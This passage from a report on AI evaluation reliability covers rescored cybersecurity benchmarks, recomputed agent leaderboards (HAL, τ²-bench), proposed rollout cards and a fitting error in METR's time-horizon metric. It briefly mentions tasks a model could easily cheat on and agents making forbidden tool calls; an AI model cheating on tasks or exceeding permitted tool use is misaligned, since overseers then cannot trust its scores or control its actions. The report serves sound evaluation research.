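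| Model | MMLU-CS, original | MMLU-CS, standardised | SecEval, original | SecEval, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemma-4 | 59.0 | 90.0 | 9.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 57.0 | 88.0 | 54.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 36.0 | 86.0 | 0.4 | 72.6 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 87.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 72.8 |
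| Primus-Merged | 66.0 | 74.0 | 12.6 | 61.7 |
| Foundation-Sec | 80.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 47.2 | 74.2 |

On MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of MMLU, specialist models took the top three places in the original evaluation. After standardisation, none of the four specialist models ranked higher than sixth. The test has only 100 questions, so each score is uncertain by up to about 7.5 points, but the larger changes in rank remained when the auditors resampled the questions.

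GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because all 2,189 requests to the model failed. SecEval's code caps replies at five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any cap below 16. The grader still marked a few answers correct because the error messages contained the right letters. With a cap of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Errors could also inflate a score. In one CTI-Bench task, models match a description of a software flaw to a standard category. When scoring, the released code skipped replies it could not parse. It parsed only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, both correct, and so reported 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, and the standardised harness gives 70.9%.

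The standardised scores also depend on the auditors' choices, so they aren't the true scores either. The auditors list four choices that others could reasonably make differently, including whether to grade a model's written reply or the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 45.7% when graded on its written replies and 86.6% when graded on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scores 85.9% and 59.2%.

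SecBench released questions but no prompt, extractor or scoring code, so the auditors had to write most of its "original" evaluation as well as the standardised one. The models averaged 59.8% under the "original" version and 81.9% under the standardised version, a 22-point gap that shows how much the scores depended on the auditors' own choices.

The rebuilt pipelines kept the original answer keys, including their errors. The auditors used disagreement among models to flag suspicious answers, and an automated search confirmed errors in 238 of the 998 answers they checked. Expert review can find such mistakes without a new harness. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) kept the original graders of four tool-use benchmarks, and their reviewers disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts.

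### Mistakes in the audits

Both audits contained mistakes of their own. In June, the chemistry auditors labelled MolForge's 10.73% result "corrected". They had stopped processing spectra in batches but were still using the suspect encoder, and a clean encoder later gave 3.29%.

The cybersecurity audit treats GPT-5.4's SecEval result inconsistently. Its SecEval average uses the model's original score of 0.3%, but its table of rank changes makes sense only if GPT-5.4 started in first place, presumably with the repaired score of 81.4%. The audit reports that nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the exception. If the rankings had used the 0.3% score, GPT-5.4 would have risen nine places on SecEval, and the correlation between the old and new rankings would be −0.52 instead of the reported 0.03.

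Its grader made mistakes too. Human reviewers found seven errors in 120 deliberately difficult cases but none in a random sample of 80. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same replies from nine of the models, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of verdicts.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined how such mistakes arise in another kind of audit. The auditor edits a benchmark's questions and measures how the scores change. Changing the layout or rewording a question should make little difference, while changing the thing the benchmark is meant to test should matter. While auditing five safety benchmarks with two models, they ran into five kinds of failure in their own software:

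| Failure | Example from their audit |
|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the model | A change of answer labels left every TruthfulQA and BBQ prompt as it was |
| The audit measures answer extraction instead of the model | The extractor could read only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA replies and marked the rest wrong |
| The scoring departs from the benchmark's rules | A scorer checked only the most probable next tokens, which could leave out the permitted answers |
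| The statistics break up pairs | Resampling original and edited questions separately made the error margins too wide |
| The metric does not suit the benchmark | A ratio penalised BBQ for behaviour that a fair model should show |

The last failure could condemn a sound benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias, so the auditor's main edit changes the social group in a question. Li and colleagues calculated

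ratio = change from the main edit / max(change from layout, change from rewording, 0.01),

where a ratio above 1 means that the main edit had the larger effect. Suppose a fair model's score changes by 0.002 on average when the group changes, by 0.03 when the layout changes and by 0.02 when the wording changes. The ratio is 0.002/0.03 = 0.07, and an auditor might conclude that BBQ barely responds to the thing it is meant to test. But a fair model should answer the same way whichever group the question mentions. If a biased model's score changed by 0.12 with the group, the ratio would be 4 and BBQ would look sound. The audit would approve the benchmark only when the model was biased.

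Rewriting the audit software would not help, because a correct program would calculate the same misleading ratio. Repairs can also introduce errors. The scorer that checked only the most probable tokens was part of a repair. It reduced the measured effects of layout and wording to exactly zero, which inflated the ratio, and the researchers noticed only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. Their study is small, and none of its ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six proposed checks, because two of the checks were not yet in place.

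### Two tests for a second implementation

The first test is whether the two implementations share code ancestry. They may import the same code or data files, or use the same trained encoder. A reader can check the imported packages and version history, and look for identical wrong outputs on unusual inputs. The people may overlap as well. Three of DiffMS's five authors were among the chemistry auditors, as were creators of MassSpecGym. They were willing to correct their own work but were not an outside team.

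The auditors' new version of MassSpecGym supplies a corrected encoder and fixed metric code for everyone to use. Any errors left in this shared code could affect every result that relies on it. As with any shared metric program, someone should keep a separately written version to check it against.

The second test is whether the authors list the choices they had to invent. Berriche and colleagues label each of their settings as retained, fixed, normalised or supplied. They also report the effect of each setting they tested separately, so a reader who disagrees with one of those choices can judge how much it matters. For example, in a task where a model has to name the hackers behind an attack, giving credit for a related group would raise Qwen3.6's score from 32% to 62%. Berriche and colleagues did not measure the effect of many other settings.

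The documentation of these eight benchmarks left half of the settings undefined, so any team working from the documentation alone would have had to choose some settings itself. If a second team lists no such choices and its scores still closely match the originals, it may well have copied the original code.

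## Two agent leaderboards recomputed from their records

The chemistry and cybersecurity auditors reran models, which becomes expensive with agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team, which runs a public ranking hosted by Princeton University, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). But HAL publishes detailed records of its runs, so an outsider can recalculate the scores without paying for new runs.

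In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) recomputed the leaderboards for HAL and τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, from their records. The search took a few days, used no model, and found four errors, each of which had produced a believable number.

### Half the episodes never reached the grader

The main error affects TAU-bench Airline, a HAL benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a customer played by another model. HAL ran nine models with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own all-purpose Generalist. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents do worse at specialised work.

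Each attempt at a task is an episode. It formally ends when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The grader runs only after that. It resets the database, carries out the actions in the answer key and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left.

The Generalist often worked through the task in its own loop, sent the customer one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not answer that message with the stop marker, so the episode never formally ended, the grader never ran and HAL stored a reward of zero. HAL could therefore record a failure even when the agent had moved a booking to the right flight and told the customer.

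Liu found that the grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes stopped after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit. Liu then replayed the agents' saved actions and scored them using the benchmark's own environment and reward function. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap with the Tool-Calling agent.

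| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

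The figures of 0.30 and 0.43 apparently include a tenth model, Claude Opus 4, which had no Tool-Calling run. Weighted by episode count, the nine models in the table average about 0.28 before the correction and 0.42 after it, compared with about 0.41 for Tool-Calling.

The tie holds only on average. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before the correction, and the order reversed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many of the remaining gaps are too small to be meaningful with 40 to 82 episodes per model. The correction matters more for the ranking of individual runs, where it reversed the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs.

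Most of the gain also comes from tasks that require the agent only to read the database. On these, the benchmark's rule passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The 23 newly passed episodes behind that rise are credible because the agent made the required change in each one. The per-model figures imply about 77 new passes in total, so roughly 50 depend on the lenient rule.

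Applying that rule to both scaffolds is fair because Tool-Calling had already benefited from it, but doing so does not show that the Generalist served those customers well. Liu gives no separate Tool-Calling figure for the tasks that require a change, so the two scaffolds may not perform equally well on them.

### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL also reports what each run cost, so readers can weigh accuracy against price. Its logging software makes one entry for a wrapper function and another for the call to the model provider inside it. Both entries can hold the same reply and token count, and HAL's cost calculation added both counts. In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the reported usage was exactly twice the true figure, and in 46 it was correct.

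The error depended on the scaffold and the model provider, so it distorted comparisons between agents. An agent that really cost $75 could appear to cost $150, more than a rival that cost $100. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, while Liu's figure is $74.99. Both are plausible prices for 50 tasks. Over all the runs Liu could check, the reported costs were 36.5% too high. HAL's team had already removed duplicate entries when preparing transcripts for another analysis, but not when calculating costs.

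The third error is in the records themselves. TAU-bench's environment lists every action carried out in it, including the grader's actions when it replays the answer key there. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's work. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed it carrying out the complete correct solution.

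Researchers who use these records to study agent behavior or train new models would be learning partly from the grader's actions. Among records whose answer key had at least two actions, replaying the stored list of actions reproduced the recorded reward 70% of the time, and 92% of the time after Liu removed the grader's actions.

### New grading code, old episodes

τ²-bench has a command that re-scores saved episodes with newer grading code, so that old results stay comparable with new ones. Liu applied it to public files under four versions of the grader and found that the re-score could itself introduce errors.

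The worst case involved telecom tasks in solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The command recognises solo mode by a single agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed a warning for each call but raised no error and still printed a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score, which shows that the name mismatch caused the drops.

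Intended changes can reorder a leaderboard too. One release corrected the grading of the banking tasks and included a warning that old and new scores were not comparable. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An earlier release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without such a warning. On four older files, the new criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 episodes, some in each direction, and moved the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points.

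### Why reviewing one component would probably miss them

Each part of the software did something reasonable. TAU-bench grades an episode when the episode ends, and the Generalist says goodbye and exits when it has finished. The error appears only when the two run together, so reviewing either one alone would not reveal it. It was also reasonable for the logging software to record both the wrapper and the call inside it, and for the grader to build the correct database in the same environment the agent had used. The search for a single agent name worked until someone added a second solo agent.

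NASA's checkers likewise found some of the Shuttle's most severe errors at the interface between its two flight programs. Different people had written the parts of HAL's pipeline at different times, and the errors weren't visible in the results because a skipped grade looks like a failure and a doubled price looks like an expensive model. Liu found them by recalculating the numbers from lower-level records.

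Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because any interactive benchmark needs a rule for when to grade and many add up costs from layered logs. That is a good reason to look for these errors, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common they are.

### What the audit rewrote and what it kept

In this report's terms, the audit was a re-score with some reimplementation. Liu wrote new code to add up costs, match recorded actions to the agent's own tool calls, and run the replay, but kept the original environment, reward function and answer keys. Rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward for all 1,951 graded records, which is good evidence that the replay followed the benchmark's rule.

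The audit therefore could not test whether the rule or the answer keys were right, and there is strong evidence that many keys were wrong. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* (another spelling of TAU-bench) lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in their grading or wording. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the other 26, some keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others include cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26, though the removed tasks may also have been harder. An agent that followed the policy could fail a faulty task in both HAL's original results and Liu's correction.

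*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* tested a reward rule from the same family. Its reviewers compared saved records with what each task claimed to measure. On retail tasks from τ³-bench, a later version, the reported score was 77.0%, but the records supported only 70.7% to 71.0%. The records conflicted with the official verdict in 24 cases, partly because the rule could accept a run in which a required action had failed.

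Liu recalculated the HAL figures with a second, separately written program, which protects against coding errors but not against a wrong assumption that both programs share. Liu's first report, in September 2026, made such an assumption by treating an episode as graded only if the answer key's actions came at the end of the record. In 73 Generalist episodes they came in the middle, because HAL had added the agent's closing message after the grader ran. Liu corrected the count on 2 November.

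### What HAL changed and what it left

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them on its own archive. The reply came before the correction for the 73 episodes, so it confirms that the errors exist but does not confirm Liu's final figures.

HAL added notes to its website saying that some costs count the same reply twice, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the grader's actions from the records. HAL did not change the published scores, the costs or the archives. Anyone who had already downloaded the records or copied a number into a paper would not see the notes.

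By 3 November the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports about their software. A volunteer had written a fix for the solo-mode error, but the τ²-bench maintainers had not adopted it.

### Fifty programs that leave out failed runs

HAL was unusual in publishing enough for someone to find its mistakes. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined the code of 50 popular projects for evaluating or training AI models, including SWE-bench, HELM and EleutherAI's harness. None reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped beside its main score. Nine logged such failures somewhere else, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 11 handled them in ways that could change the published number. (One project is in two groups because it treats two benchmarks differently.)

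The researchers chose the projects deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for all evaluation software. The result also depends partly on settings. By default, Inspect stops when a sample causes an error, so the error is hard to overlook, but if the user tells it to continue, it gives no breakdown of errors.

Masters and colleagues read the code of four programs to predict what each would do if a container, the isolated environment in which SWE-bench runs its tests, timed out. The same timeout could lead to three different scores. The official harness would count the task as failed. A training library called verifiers might try again and pass it. The agents SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent could leave the task out of the submitted file, which would remove it from the denominator.

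The researchers also re-scored saved results, changing only the rule that turned them into a number:

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPQA | How the program runs or extracts answers | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp | Fixed rules or an AI judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing answers count as failures | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
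| TAU-bench | Whether to compare databases or actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

The SWE-bench case is the easiest to reconstruct. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted nothing for four. The published gaps imply that they solved about 117 and 195 tasks respectively. SWE-agent therefore scores 23.4% over all 500 tasks and 26.0% (117/450) over the tasks it answered, while Agentless scores 39.0% and 39.3% (195/496). Leaving out missing answers raises the score more for the agent with more of them.

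The largest shift was on MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent's submissions beat the median competitor 34.2% of the time and earned a gold medal 13.3% of the time. These rates measure different things, and a clear label would prevent any confusion. The TAU-bench result is more worrying, because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent completed the task, and the choice between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

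Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, including the MMLU gap between harnesses. They classify only five of these as comparing two rules on the same output or run. In one of the five, which resembles HAL's cost error, two ways of counting stored text that the model reused gave 130,213 and 260,421 tokens for a single request.

### What a rollout card stores

A rollout is the record of one episode. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with every agent score, so that others can calculate it again or measure something else. The card has three main parts:

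- the record itself, with the task, the state of the environment, every message and tool call, the files produced, the timing, and any failure or cancellation
- the rules that turned the records into scores, with their code, settings or version where available
- a "drops manifest" for each score, which lists the data that the rule used, filtered out or merged

In the hypothetical bookkeeping benchmark, the manifest for the 75.0% score would show that the rule had left out 20 server timeouts. A reader who thought the timeouts should count as failures could then calculate a score of 72.0% without running the model.

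Researchers can also use old records to answer new questions. In one released set, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 replies whose text was safe, but in 1,002 of those cases the agent had made a forbidden tool call. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored saved runs from eight benchmarks. On one, ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the ten best agents, but all ten tied when graded only on whether they beat the median human.

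A card is meant to show which part of the system took each action, but it can only be as accurate as the record in it. If HAL had filled one in from its existing list, the card would still have attributed the grader's actions to the agent. Some records also contain too little information to show whether a task succeeded. For AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phones, *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* could not decide half of the cases, so the score, reported as 61.0%, could have been anything from 15.9% to 65.9%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that AI judges reviewing computer-use records without screenshots detected only about half as many of the cases in which the official grader had wrongly failed an agent as they did with screenshots.

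A saved record also cannot show whether an agent would succeed again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark's grader on saved outputs and found recorded passes that it now scored at zero. But to test stability, they had to run the agents five times. Results changed between pass, partial success and failure on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent.

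### Cheap checks and a full rewrite

Liu proposes several checks that need only a few lines of code each:

| Check | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Report the share of episodes that the grader scored | The Generalist's 51% |
| Divide the cost over all log entries by the cost over outermost entries only | A ratio of 2 where HAL counted calls twice |
| Label each action as the agent's, the customer's or the grader's | The answer key in the agent's record |
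| Name the grader's version and list every verdict that a re-score changes | The reordering of τ²-bench's leaderboard |
| Stop a re-score if too many replayed calls give a different result | The collapse of the telecom scores |

Liu also suggests putting a file of known errors inside each archive so that corrections stay with the data. The drops manifest overlaps with the first check, but it covers anything a scoring rule leaves out, including runs that crashed before grading.

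These checks can run on every evaluation, but each tests for a kind of error that someone has already thought of. A pipeline could pass all of them with a wrong answer key or a badly worded prompt. A full rewrite can expose errors that nobody was looking for.

An independent reimplementation might still have missed HAL's main error. If a second team had followed the same rule of grading an episode only when it formally ends, its harness would have skipped the same Generalist episodes. The two scores would have agreed even though both were too low.

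Chance variation also limits what a comparison of scores can detect. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* rebuilds τ²-bench in Inspect and compares GPT-5's scores with those on the official leaderboard. GPT-5 scores 82.5% on retail tasks in the rebuilt version and 81.6% on the leaderboard, 58.0% and 62.5% on airline tasks, and 93.9% and 95.8% on telecom tasks. The standard error for the airline score is 7.1 points, so even a 13-point error might have passed for chance. Rewriting the code was more informative than comparing the scores. The programmers noticed that the original had no table for one kind of banking report, so when agents tried to file one, nothing was saved and no error appeared. The grader did not detect this because it used the same faulty code to build the database it expected.

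## METR's time-horizon metric after a new harness and a fitting error

HAL's worst error stopped half of one agent's episodes from reaching the grader. A metric can also be wrong when every grade is right, if the program that turns the grades into the published number has an error. This happened to the time horizon, a widely followed measure of AI progress from METR, a non-profit research group.

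### From pass rates to a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the metric with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. Each model tried each task about eight times.

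Models succeed less often on longer tasks. To each model's results METR fits a logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% at the geometric mean of the two lengths, √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. At 15 minutes, success is four times as likely as failure, so (60/15)^β = 4 and β = 1. The 80% horizon is

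h × (1/4)^(1/β),

which is 15 minutes here, as it should be.

No such curve passes through the results of 170 real tasks. The program therefore looks for the h and β that make the results most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood

L = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)],

where S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded and w is the task's weight. A task from a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

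METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task.

### The same tasks in two harnesses

In January 2026 METR changed its harness and its tasks at the same time. It moved from Vivaria, its own harness, to the UK institute's Inspect. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. METR generally removed or revised tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring code was faulty or a model could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human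 times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The published changes range from −57% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to +55% for GPT-5. To find out how much the harness contributed, METR ran the old tasks in both harnesses with five models and the new tasks in both with three. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
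|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

On the new tasks, the harness made almost no difference. On the old ones, its apparent effect ranged from −35% for GPT-4o to +34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones, so some of these differences are probably chance. METR concludes that the changes came mainly from the tasks and random variation, and that the harness contributed relatively little. Results for the three models measured on both task sets with both harnesses support this, but METR gives no such breakdown for GPT-5, whose horizon rose the most. The harness apparently played no part in the 35% drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4,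 which METR tested on the new tasks in Vivaria because the model was being withdrawn.

The Inspect horizons all fell within Vivaria's confidence intervals, but METR acknowledges that this is a lenient test. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, even though both harnesses ran the same tasks. METR also compared success rates task by task, which is a more sensitive test, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suspects that this was due to differences in the scaffold and its prompts.

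This was a useful but only partly independent check of the harness. METR moved its own tasks to the new harness, along with the scoring code that each task contains. It also fitted the curves to both sets of results in the same way, so an error in the fit affected every column of the table.

### The penalty in the fit

METR corrected it on 3 March 2026. The program had used regularisation, which means adding a penalty to a fit, usually to stop it from following noise too closely. As Alexander Barry explains in a note for METR, the program should have maximised L. It had maximised, up to a constant factor,

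10 × L − β².

The penalty grows with the slope, so the winning curve was slightly shallower than the one that fitted the data best.

A shallower slope also moves the horizon. Because the penalty applies only to β, the fitted curve must still match the average success rate over all the tasks. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, and flattening the curve lowers the predicted success on them. To restore the average, the curve shifts towards longer tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening the curve raises the predicted success on them and the horizon falls.

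The effect resembles tilting a plank about a point near the middle of the task lengths. Suppose that point is at 60 minutes and the slope falls from 1 to 0.8, an exaggerated change:

| Success on 60-minute tasks | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One third (weak model) | 30 → 25 | 7.5 → 4.5 |
| One half | 60 → 60 | 15 → 11 |
| Two thirds (strong model) | 120 → 143 | 30 → 25 |

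The 80% horizon falls in every row because a shallower curve drops below 80% sooner.

Barry reports the same pattern in METR's results. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It changed earlier models' 50% horizons less, but had a larger effect on their 80% horizons. The program still contains the penalty, but its multiplier is now 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

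METR does not say who found the mistake or how in its note, its update log or its *Progress Report* (2026), which lists the correction among the group's publications.

### Which check would have caught it

METR publishes its analysis code and data, but rerunning the code would have reproduced the fitting error. Finding the same horizons on another website doesn't necessarily confirm them either. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis.

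Writing a new fit from the formula in the 2025 paper would have had a good chance of exposing the penalty, because that formula does not include one. It would have taken only a few lines of code, since the grades already existed. Like a re-score by ordinary code, the fit is not random, so even a 2% gap between the two fits would have needed an explanation.

Someone reimplementing the fit could still have missed the error. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, adds a similar penalty to logistic regression unless the user turns it off, so two programmers could make the same mistake without knowing it. Kwa and colleagues also mention in passing that the growth trend is not sensitive to regularisation, and they varied the penalty's strength in one analysis, so a careful reader might have thought a penalty was intended. Their claim about the trend was reasonable in March 2025, when the best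 model had a horizon of about an hour, but it did not show that individual horizons would remain reliable as models approached the longest tasks.

Simulated data would have tested the fitting program without a second team. A programmer can choose a horizon and a slope, generate successes and failures from that curve, and check whether the program recovers both numbers. The test should include weak and strong models, because the 50% horizon in the middle row of the table above is correct despite the penalty.

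Neither method would reveal a weakness in the formula itself. Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, much as the penalty did, and without them the curve becomes steeper. The program follows its specification, so a faithful reimplementation would give the same odd result. Testing a property that any sensible metric should have, such as never falling when a model does better, could reveal the problem.

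### What separate reanalyses found

At least one outsider had refitted METR's data before the correction. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's, but very different 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes when averaging over easy and hard tasks.

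Thomas Kwa and Barry discussed the gap with Moss in the comments. For the newest model in the analysis, Moss's figure for typical tasks was about 110 minutes and METR's was 42. They considered differences in task difficulty and noise in the human times, but nobody mentioned the penalty, which was lowering METR's 80% horizons at the time. The penalty probably explained only a small part of the gap. But Moss had deliberately changed the statistical model, so nobody expected the numbers to match, and the effect of a coding error could be mistaken for a legitimate difference. Reproducing METR's own curve before changing the assumptions would have separated coding errors from the effects of the new assumptions.

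Later reanalyses mostly tested METR's assumptions. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced the logistic curve with one that only has to fall or stay level as tasks get longer. This gave a doubling time of 130 days, compared with 121 for the logistic curve. The horizon estimates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5's was 1.8 hours, half of METR's January figure.

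Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Allowing for this moved some models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. A standard logistic fit predicts that the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%.

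In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the figures for how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

These studies agree that the growth rate is much more robust than any single model's horizon. However, they all started from METR's tasks and grades, so their agreement is no evidence that the tasks and grades are right.

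### The error beside METR's own uncertainty

The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written two days after the correction, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the correction had lowered this figure by the full 20%, the old value would have been about 15 hours, well inside the interval.

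Barry's note also estimates how much other choices matter:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| The penalty | Correction lowered recent models by up to 20% |
| Shape of the curve | Alternatives lower recent models by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Lowers Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%; usually 5–10% either way for others |
| Noise in task lengths | Correcting it might lower the best models by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
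| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way |

METR's intervals fully cover only the last of these. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts and fitting the same kind of curve to each sample, so a mistake in the fitting method affects every fit. A coding error can therefore look unimportant next to a wide interval, even though the interval gives no sign of the error.

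The penalty also pushed the estimates for strong and weak models in opposite directions, which slightly exaggerated the growth between them. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or 7.5 doublings. Overstating the second figure by 25%, the most that the correction implies, adds about 0.3 of a doubling, or 4%. Someone forecasting the trend could almost ignore this. But if a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 14 hours, a 25% overestimate would have triggered them for a model whose actual horizon was 12 hours.

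As models have improved, their estimated horizons have come to depend more on the formula used for the fit. The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of a strong model's curve. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

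## When an independent reimplementation should be required

When a company's safeguards depend on a score, even a modest error like METR's can matter. Rules for AI companies increasingly call for outside evaluators and reproducible results, but an evaluation can meet both conditions even if everyone involved runs the same faulty program.

### What current rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has some of the most detailed rules. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the models that could do the most serious harm and requires their evaluations to be accurate, representative of behaviour outside the test, and reproducible. The code of practice defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, which describes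 a rerun rather than a reimplementation.

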